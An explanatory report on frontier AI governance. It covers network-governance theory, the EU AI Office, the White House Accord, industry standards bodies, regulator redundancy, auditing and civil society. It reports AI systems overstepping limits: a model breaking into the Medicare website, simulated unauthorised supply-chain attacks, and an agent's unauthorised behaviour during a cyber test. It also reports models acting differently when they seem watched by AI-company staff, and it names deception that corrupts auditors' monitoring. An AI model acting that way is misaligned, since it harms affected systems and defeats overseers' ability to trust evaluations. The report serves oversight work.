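Researchers in public administration study this problem as network governance, which means steering independent organisations towards a shared goal without one hierarchy over them all. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three forms. Under shared governance, the members decide everything together and nobody acts for them all. In a lead-organisation network, one member makes the main decisions and also does some of the ordinary work, as a hospital might when leading a group of local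 clinics. In the third form, the members let a separate administrative body run the network, and this body provides no services of its own. It may be one coordinator or an office with staff and a board, and a government can impose it.

Which form works best depends, in their theory, on four conditions.

| Form | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
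| Shared governance | Widespread among members | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

Shared skills are abilities that the network as a whole needs but its members may lack, such as monitoring quality or settling disputes. In AI safety, they would include testing powerful models and investigating incidents that involve several companies.

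Members who govern jointly need to trust one another, because each depends on all the rest. With a leader, each member mainly has to trust the leader. A separate body requires an intermediate level of trust, since its members must trust one another enough to supervise its staff together. The number of members also matters, because somebody has to maintain the relationship between each pair. Six organisations form 15 pairs, while 27 form 351. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members. A leader can hold a network together when the other members only partly agree with the network's goals, though perhaps not for long.

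Each form also has typical problems. Joint decisions take time, and a few tired members may do most of the work. A leader is quicker but may run the network for its own benefit. A separate body has to satisfy both its members and the outside world, and may neglect one of them until a crisis. Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from shared governance towards a leader or a separate body, and seldom back. They think a network that has a separate body is unlikely to change form again.

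Provan and Kenis drew these propositions from earlier studies and their own observations, and did not test them. Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues conclude in *Modes of network governance revisited* that researchers have since adopted the framework widely, but this doesn't show that its predictions are right. The theory also assumes that members follow the network's rules voluntarily. AI companies can profit by breaking a shared rule, so what a coordinating body can compel them to do matters just as much.

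### Six arrangements compared

The table covers the main arrangements as of December 2026. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most powerful AI models.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What it can compel | Who pays | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, with its board, scientific panel and advisory forum | Commission staff, 27 member states, independent experts, and advisers from companies, universities and civil society | Information, access to models, corrections, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | The EU budget | No kind of institution, but only public ones make decisions |
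| White House Accord | Six companies and a US government task force | Nothing by law | Each company, for its own controls and auditor | Societal institutions; knowledge institutions, except as hired evaluators |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Only what members agree to in contracts | Member companies | Public and societal institutions |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Undecided | Probably mostly industry | Public and societal institutions |
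| International network of government AI institutes | Institutes or offices from nine countries and the EU | Nothing as a network | Member governments | Private and societal institutions |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 193 states; 40 experts | Nothing | The UN and voluntary donors | None from the discussions, but companies and civil society have no vote |

Of these arrangements, only the EU AI Office can punish a company. Those with the most members and those closest to the developers have the least legal power.

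### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, test the model, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the EU market. It is also the administrative centre of a network of national authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. Suppose that, once the high-risk duties apply, dosing products in three countries make the same mistake because of a flaw in the model they are all built on. Each national authority might see only one faulty product. Their representatives could notice at the Board that the cases match, and the AI Office can make the developer correct the model. A national authority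 that cannot get information about a model can ask the Office for it, and the Office must supply it within 30 days.

The scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Office can then investigate. The advisory forum includes large and small companies, universities and civil society groups. It gives opinions but cannot start an investigation, so a patients' group on the forum that learned of the dosing errors would have to persuade somebody else to act.

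This structure fits fairly well with Provan and Kenis's conditions for having a separate body run a network. The network has many members, needs rare technical skills, and has a law that states its common goal. The fit is weaker on supervision. In their theory, members supervise the body that runs the network, but the AI Board can only advise the AI Office, which answers to the Commission. The AI Office's powers are also mainly limited to models that companies sell or offer in Europe, and the OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare website was still being tested and had not been released.

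### The White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent office. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the industry's computing power, are not among the signatories. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company promised four layers of control:

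- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord's wording, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, limits what the auditor has to find out. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A weak control can operate exactly as its designers intended, just as a reliable part can belong to an unsafe system. An auditor could therefore approve a company that monitors its agents for the wrong behaviour. (Whether an auditor paid by the company can be independent is a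 further problem.)

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could close this gap. For now, each company sets its own. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December, after meeting the companies, the administration's task force announced deadlines for the promises. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list of companies now names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February.

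Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

The six companies are few enough for shared governance but lack the trust and agreement it needs. Two weeks before the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called warnings about AI's dangers "irresponsible", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. The task force partly makes up for this lack by acting as a leader. The September text contained no dates, and the companies agreed on dates only after the task force brought them together.

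The obvious objection to the accord is that companies face no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and left the companies to police themselves, though the accord does mention possible future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

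The accord's defenders can point to pressure on companies from outside its text. The administration has considerable informal power over AI companies, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that a bill requiring federal approval before each release would in effect formalise its current approach. State law may also help, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that wrote the accord's controls into its framework could face a state penalty for ignoring them.

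Both replies have some merit, but neither makes the accord enforceable. Informal power depends on what the White House wants at the time, and the White House can use it to reward friends. A company can leave the accord's promises out of its California framework. The first useful evidence will come in January, when outsiders can check whether all six companies have named an auditor and what they asked the auditor to examine.

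### The Frontier Model Forum

Industry had a coordinating body well before the accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. It has its own staff, which makes it a separate administrative body in Provan and Kenis's terms. It publishes technical guidance and helped set up a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

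Such an agreement suits problems where each member's work adds to the others'. If one developer finds a way around its safeguards, the others can check for the same weakness within days, and a small group can keep the details from attackers. But telling the Forum about a weakness does not inform hospitals, regulators or the public. The Forum also has no authority to stop a member from releasing a model.

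### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders now want a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

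The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, although they had first wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed it. Officials then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

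The Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. Certified auditors with a common standard could assess whether a company's controls are good enough, which the accord does not require. A common format for incident reports would also make it easier to compare developers' failures.

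The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests, however. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The Standards Authority would have no regulator above it, and membership would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a test result could leave. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

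A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason: companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same three companies founded the Forum three years earlier, so they ought to explain what the new body could do that the Forum could not. The best answer is testing and certification, but both depend on powers the companies have yet to define.

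### Would it shut out smaller developers?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have particular reason to worry. OpenAI could manage a rule requiring developers to monitor every user or withdraw a model after an incident, but an open-model developer could not obey it, because copies of the model would already be on other people's computers.

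The plan's defenders have several good replies. The Standards Authority would choose which models to evaluate based on their capabilities, so a small firm with a modest model would have no new work. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round. An open model that turns out to be dangerous cannot be recalled, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Hassabis also wants industry to pay for the computing power that large tests need, which could spare smaller developers some of the cost.

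Those replies work only if the people who set the threshold have nothing to gain from where it falls. Such a conflict of interest arose in the building trade in 1980, when makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to vote at the annual meeting of an American fire safety association. The recruits helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic pipe, by 394 votes to 390. The association's code was voluntary, but many local governments had adopted it as law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a plastic pipe maker's antitrust claim to stand.

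Competition law is therefore a problem for the founders as well as a protection for their rivals. US courts usually accept safety standards that come from a fair and open process. They are much more suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like one. Government supervision can protect companies that make such agreements. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that competition law did not forbid the exchange's fixed commissions, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to oversee them. The three companies lose some of this protection, as well as credibility, by going ahead without the government.

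According to Provan and Kenis's theory, a separate body needs fairly high agreement on goals, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have. Adding Meta, Nvidia and the open-model developers would make the Standards Authority fairer and more credible, but harder to run. If Provan and Kenis are right that such bodies seldom change form, the founding rules need to include seats for governments, smaller developers and the public, though the founders may be tempted to start small and widen it later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* likewise argued in July that early design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator could work.

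### Overlap with the government's testing centre

The US government already tests frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Standards Authority's working group has not decided whether the new body should run its own tests. 李 reports that some members think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex testing and want the new body to supplement its work.

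Two testing bodies could waste scarce experts on the same work and let a company advertise whichever result looks better. But if CAISI is short of staff and computing power, a second laboratory could examine models that would otherwise go to market with little outside testing.

CAISI and an industry body could sensibly divide the work according to the information each can get. CAISI can work with the intelligence agencies, so it is better placed to test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons or attacks on classified networks. An industry body could more easily write a common format for incident reports, because its members hold the records. When both test the same model, each should publish its results.

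### Cooperation between governments

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator. Ten members is slightly more than Provan and Kenis think suits shared governance, so they would expect a change like the appointment of a coordinator.

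The network's members have run joint tests, in which several institutes ran the same tests on the same model, sometimes in different languages, and compared results. These comparisons are useful because small differences in method can change a score. If institutes agree on the method, a company may not have to repeat a test for every country, and a government with few experts can use another's findings. But the network cannot make a developer hand over a model. Most members, with the exception of the EU AI Office, rely on voluntary agreements with companies. China, whose companies make the best open models, was not a founding member.

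China does take part at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts serve as individuals and write a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but they are not allowed to tell governments what to do. Neither body covers military AI.

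Provan and Kenis see little point in a network whose members hardly agree on anything, and 193 states disagree about a lot. But the scientific panel needs less agreement than the dialogue. Experts from rival countries may agree on what a model can do even if their governments never agree on who should control it. The panel is also one of the few places where countries that only import AI can help decide which harms to study.

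On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. An international body that could inspect companies would need the consent of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. As of December 2026, neither has agreed to one.

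### One central body

A single country could realistically have a central regulator. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how much the government would do itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the companies' own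 staff could use them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

A central regulator of this kind would solve problems that none of the voluntary arrangements can. It could impose the penalties that commercial rivalry makes necessary, and if it covered every developer, none would fear slowing down alone. Engineers would have one place to report concerns, and companies would no longer have to meet several conflicting standards. The regulator would also bring scarce experts together in one laboratory. If a dangerous model got through, it would be clear that the regulator should have stopped it.

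### Several overlapping bodies

The case against relying on one regulator is that it will sometimes be wrong. It may lack information, adopt the views of the companies it deals with every day, or lose its independence after an election. The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, which can conflict with blocking an American product. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. No public evidence connects those gifts to the terms of the accord, but they show why a country might not want AI safety to depend on one set of officials.

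For example, when the federal recall failed to keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could use its own powers to ban them from the state's freeways. If the recall had been the only control, the cars could have kept driving on those freeways until Waymo or NHTSA acted.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the general argument for overlapping agencies in 1969, comparing them to the spare systems in an aircraft. Some arithmetic shows the argument's strength and limits. Suppose one regulator misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones, and a second makes independent mistakes at the same rates.

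| Who can block a release | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two regulators | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two regulators, only if both agree | 19% | 0.25% |

Adding a second regulator makes the public much safer if either one can block a model alone, but it also nearly doubles the number of mistaken refusals. If both must agree to block it, the public is less safe than with one regulator. The effect of adding bodies to the network therefore depends on what each can do alone.

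The figures are also correct only if the regulators make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same auditor's report, they will tend to miss the same models, and the 1% rises back towards 10%. This could easily happen in the United States. The Standards Authority might certify the auditors whom companies hire under the accord, and a federal regulator might then rely on those auditors' reports. Three bodies would appear to have checked the model, although only the auditor had tested it. Cheng's warning about redundancy applies too, because each body may work less carefully if it expects another to catch its mistakes.

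Overlap burdens small developers more than large ones, because a company needs lawyers to deal with several regulators and a small developer may have none. It can also confuse people in an emergency, as the two American notices on cryptography did.

### Dividing power and information

These arguments concern different jobs, so a country need not apply the same one to every job. Setting binding limits and coordinating an emergency response both need one body with clear authority. Detecting problems is easier when several bodies have their own evidence. A federal regulator could hold the main power to block a release, while state regulators, universities and patients' groups kept the right to examine systems, publish their findings and demand an answer. States could also keep emergency powers over uses within their borders. All three bills in Congress would allow this arrangement, because none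 would displace stronger state laws.

The same division could work across borders with less agreement than a world regulator would need. Each government would keep the power to block models in its own market, and the international network would develop common tests. Institutes should still run some tests they design themselves, because a flaw in a common test would otherwise mislead every government at once.

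Timing is the main weakness of the central option in the United States. Congress has passed none of these bills. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would double about five times before those measures began.

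The accord and the Standards Authority could be useful because they let companies start writing test methods and incident formats without waiting for Congress. The companies should write them so that a public regulator can take them over, and should agree to that possibility in the founding rules. Otherwise, a future regulator could face an industry authority that already has staff, certified auditors and good reasons to resist being replaced.

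## Can research bodies, auditors and civil society act as a check?

Regulators and industry authorities learn much of what they know about AI models from the developers. Government testing institutes, private auditors, universities, journalists and organisations of affected people can sometimes find things out for themselves. How well they do so depends on what they are allowed to see and whether they can withstand the consequences of reporting unwelcome findings. Even good findings change little unless somebody has to respond to them.

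### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put AISI's technical staff at over 100 and its annual funding at £66 million. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, employs between 21 and 50 people. Specialised safety evaluators together probably employ only a few hundred people.

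AISI examines models by agreement with their developers, usually on confidential terms. Most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, so they can send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer can. AISI often gets models before release and with some safeguards switched off, so it can measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its earlier networks contained a weakness for the models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)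 that AISI had spent five months on the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

AISI concluded that its results supported rating both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own risk scale. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The results are better evidence for the second ability, because Zero Energy was a single simulated network. It also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

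OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at its launch two weeks earlier, so this was an easy case. If the company had chosen a lower rating, AISI could have published its disagreement but could not have stopped the release. The finding was still useful outside OpenAI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

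AISI can also influence a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems that developers then fixed. But when AISI tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The institute needs developers' goodwill, and it belongs to a government department that also wants to do business with them. In 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their AI in public services. AISI has still published unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's previous models had.

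Testing can itself create hazards, so testing bodies that handle dangerous models also need outside scrutiny. AISI has published an incident report on unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made and said more work remained.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

A model test measures what one model does under certain conditions. A third-party audit also examines the developer, including its unreleased models, security and decision-making. In the Medicare breach, a test of OpenAI's next product would have missed the experimental model responsible. An auditor of the whole company could have asked which experimental models had internet access and how soon anyone read their activity logs.

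Brundage and colleagues call judging a company by one of its parts an "abstraction error." An auditor might examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company might change a filter after the test, or connect a safe model to a tool that makes it dangerous. It might also protect its public product well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

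They propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an auditor was able to check.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system; a few internal documents and interviews | Differences between written policy and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
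| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal workings of key systems; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, including its internal workings; any decision or process | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | New methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

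At the higher levels, auditors would also check how a company used its computing power. If its chips did more work than its declared projects needed, the company might be training a model in secret.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 and the top two levels perhaps during 2027, given enough investment. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has also read an unredacted safety document, which let it tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

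Several of the paper's authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell audits. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) that month, as Fortune reported. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) describes it as a research institute that plans some trial audits, rather than an audit firm. Even so, the Medicare breach supports the case for auditing whole companies.

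Deep access can make an auditor less independent. Amodei has promised outside evaluators at Anthropic employee-level access and the right to publish what they find. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people as well as documents. But he thinks auditors who have desks in the building and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

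Anthropic reserves the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards, however, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An auditor could reduce this danger by stating publicly whether the redactions were justified, as METR did, and by rotating the staff it places inside the company.

The model can also distort the result. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to detect.

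### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An audit firm that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep that developer happy, because its contract for next year might depend on the result even if its fee does not. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. Frontier AI has too few developers for this rule to work easily. If one firm audited all six companies that promised to hire an auditor under the White House Accord, and had no other clients, each would provide about 17% of its income on average. A firm with only one or two of these clients would depend far more on each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could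 also take on other work.

Eight organisations, including METR and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its published standard for evaluators, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the findings, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and protects their freedom to choose their methods. These rules are sensible, but evaluators who follow them may still fear losing access to the next model.

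The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from audits of factory pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with nearly 500 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

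The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone. Checking a chimney measurement is also easier than checking a judgment about a company's safety culture. Still, paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Developers could pay a levy into the fund, or insurers could hire the auditors, since an insurer loses money when an auditor misses a risk. Brundage and colleagues have not settled on a payment model but want progress by the end of 2026. They also propose a body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

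Someone must then act on the audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The EU has made a start. Its code of practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified evaluators, and its AI Office can order a developer to correct a model. An auditor who reports only to the developer's board depends on the directors to insist on changes.

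### How independent are universities?

University researchers can study questions that no client would pay to have answered. But studying the largest models takes computing power and skilled staff, and companies have most of both. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

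Public investment has since helped, but the gap is still wide. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for British researchers that opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia processors, roughly a twentieth as many as xAI's Colossus had.

Many academics also take money from the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI professors at four leading North American universities. Of the professors whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. A grant does not prove that a professor's findings are biased, but a professor who criticizes the company could lose its funding.

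People also move between these institutions. *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's SB 53 by researchers from universities and policy institutes, lists its contributors' later jobs (Ziosi, 2026). One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports under the law. Such moves bring expertise to both regulators and companies, but they also mean that a researcher may be assessing a future employer.

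A university can still protect work that a company would prefer not to publish. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru objected and then left the company, though she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. The paper appeared the next year. Two of its authors were from the University of Washington, and Google had no authority over them.

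Researchers can sometimes study a developer's software without its permission by working with its customers. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues used records from a large American hospital to study software that selected patients for extra care. They needed the hospital's permission to start, but not the developer's. The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the problem in its own data and worked with the researchers, who reduced the measured bias by 84%.

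### Civil society in committees and in court

Civil society groups have the least access to models, but they hear from people who live with the results. They have had little success getting this knowledge into European technical standards. A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. These standards matter because regulators will presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the official standards that cover them.

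Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee in *Bias Baked In* (January 2025). It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and only 9% represented civil society. Dobbe cites the group's conclusion that attempts to broaden participation had not stopped companies from writing the rules for their own products.

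A count of members does not show who wrote which clause, and a technical standards committee needs engineers who have built the products. The formal votes are also cast by national standards bodies, not individual members. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a company can pay an employee to attend all of them, while a patients' group with a handful of staff cannot. This imbalance matters most when the standard has to settle a question outside engineering, such as how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable.

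Affected people have had more success once a system is in use. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades for school-leavers whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39% of teachers' proposed grades. Students protested, and the government dropped the model's grades within four days. Although the model was fairly simple, no technical finding could have brought about that reversal as quickly. Every student had received a grade on the same day and could compare it with the teacher's.

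The Dutch families accused of benefits fraud waited much longer. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the tax authority was treating many parents at one childcare agency the same way, and began to challenge it. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered much of the scandal, with help from members of parliament. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers brought the separate case against the SyRI profiling system. Together they could pay for and publicise a lawsuit that few of the people profiled could have brought alone.

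A court ruling can change how an authority uses a system without ending its use. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police, with support from the campaign group Liberty, after the force scanned his face in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force later resumed using the technology under new policies.

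In each of these cases, somebody knew or suspected that a system had affected them. A patient may never learn that their doctor relied on an AI scribe's wrong note. Civil society can do little about such harms unless hospitals disclose their use of AI, or an auditor or researcher finds a pattern of errors.

### Whose knowledge counts?

The dispute over expertise goes back to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report surveys the risks of general-purpose models and concentrates on technical ways to reduce them.

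Dobbe mainly criticises it for treating safety as the reliability of a model. Its glossary defines safety largely as avoiding harmful outputs, and a "system" as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the users and their organisations. On this definition, a hospital's staffing and a citizen's right to appeal lie outside the system, so an engineer would not think of changing them to make it safer.

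He also objects to the phrase "unintended harm" for damage that users did not mean to cause. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in certain settings, they can foresee the harm, whatever the user intended. The phrase can therefore shift responsibility from a company that knows about a fault to a user who could not have spotted it.

The criticism is fair about the definitions but less so about the report as a whole. By Dobbe's own account, the report acknowledges that tests often miss hazards because they differ from real use, that companies know far more than governments, and that competition pushes safety aside. It even recommends system safety methods, though not in its summary. The second edition, published in February 2026, also discusses how organisations manage risk and how society can become more resilient, but its main subject is still what general-purpose models can do.

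A strong argument for technical testing is that it can find a danger before anyone is hurt. No affected person could have warned that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into a well-protected network, because it had not yet done so. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, similarly told Krywko that monitoring samples of real conversations does not let researchers anticipate new problems. Tests also catch more ordinary faults. Simulated consultations in Ontario revealed that AI scribes were inventing information, which busy doctors might have taken months to notice.

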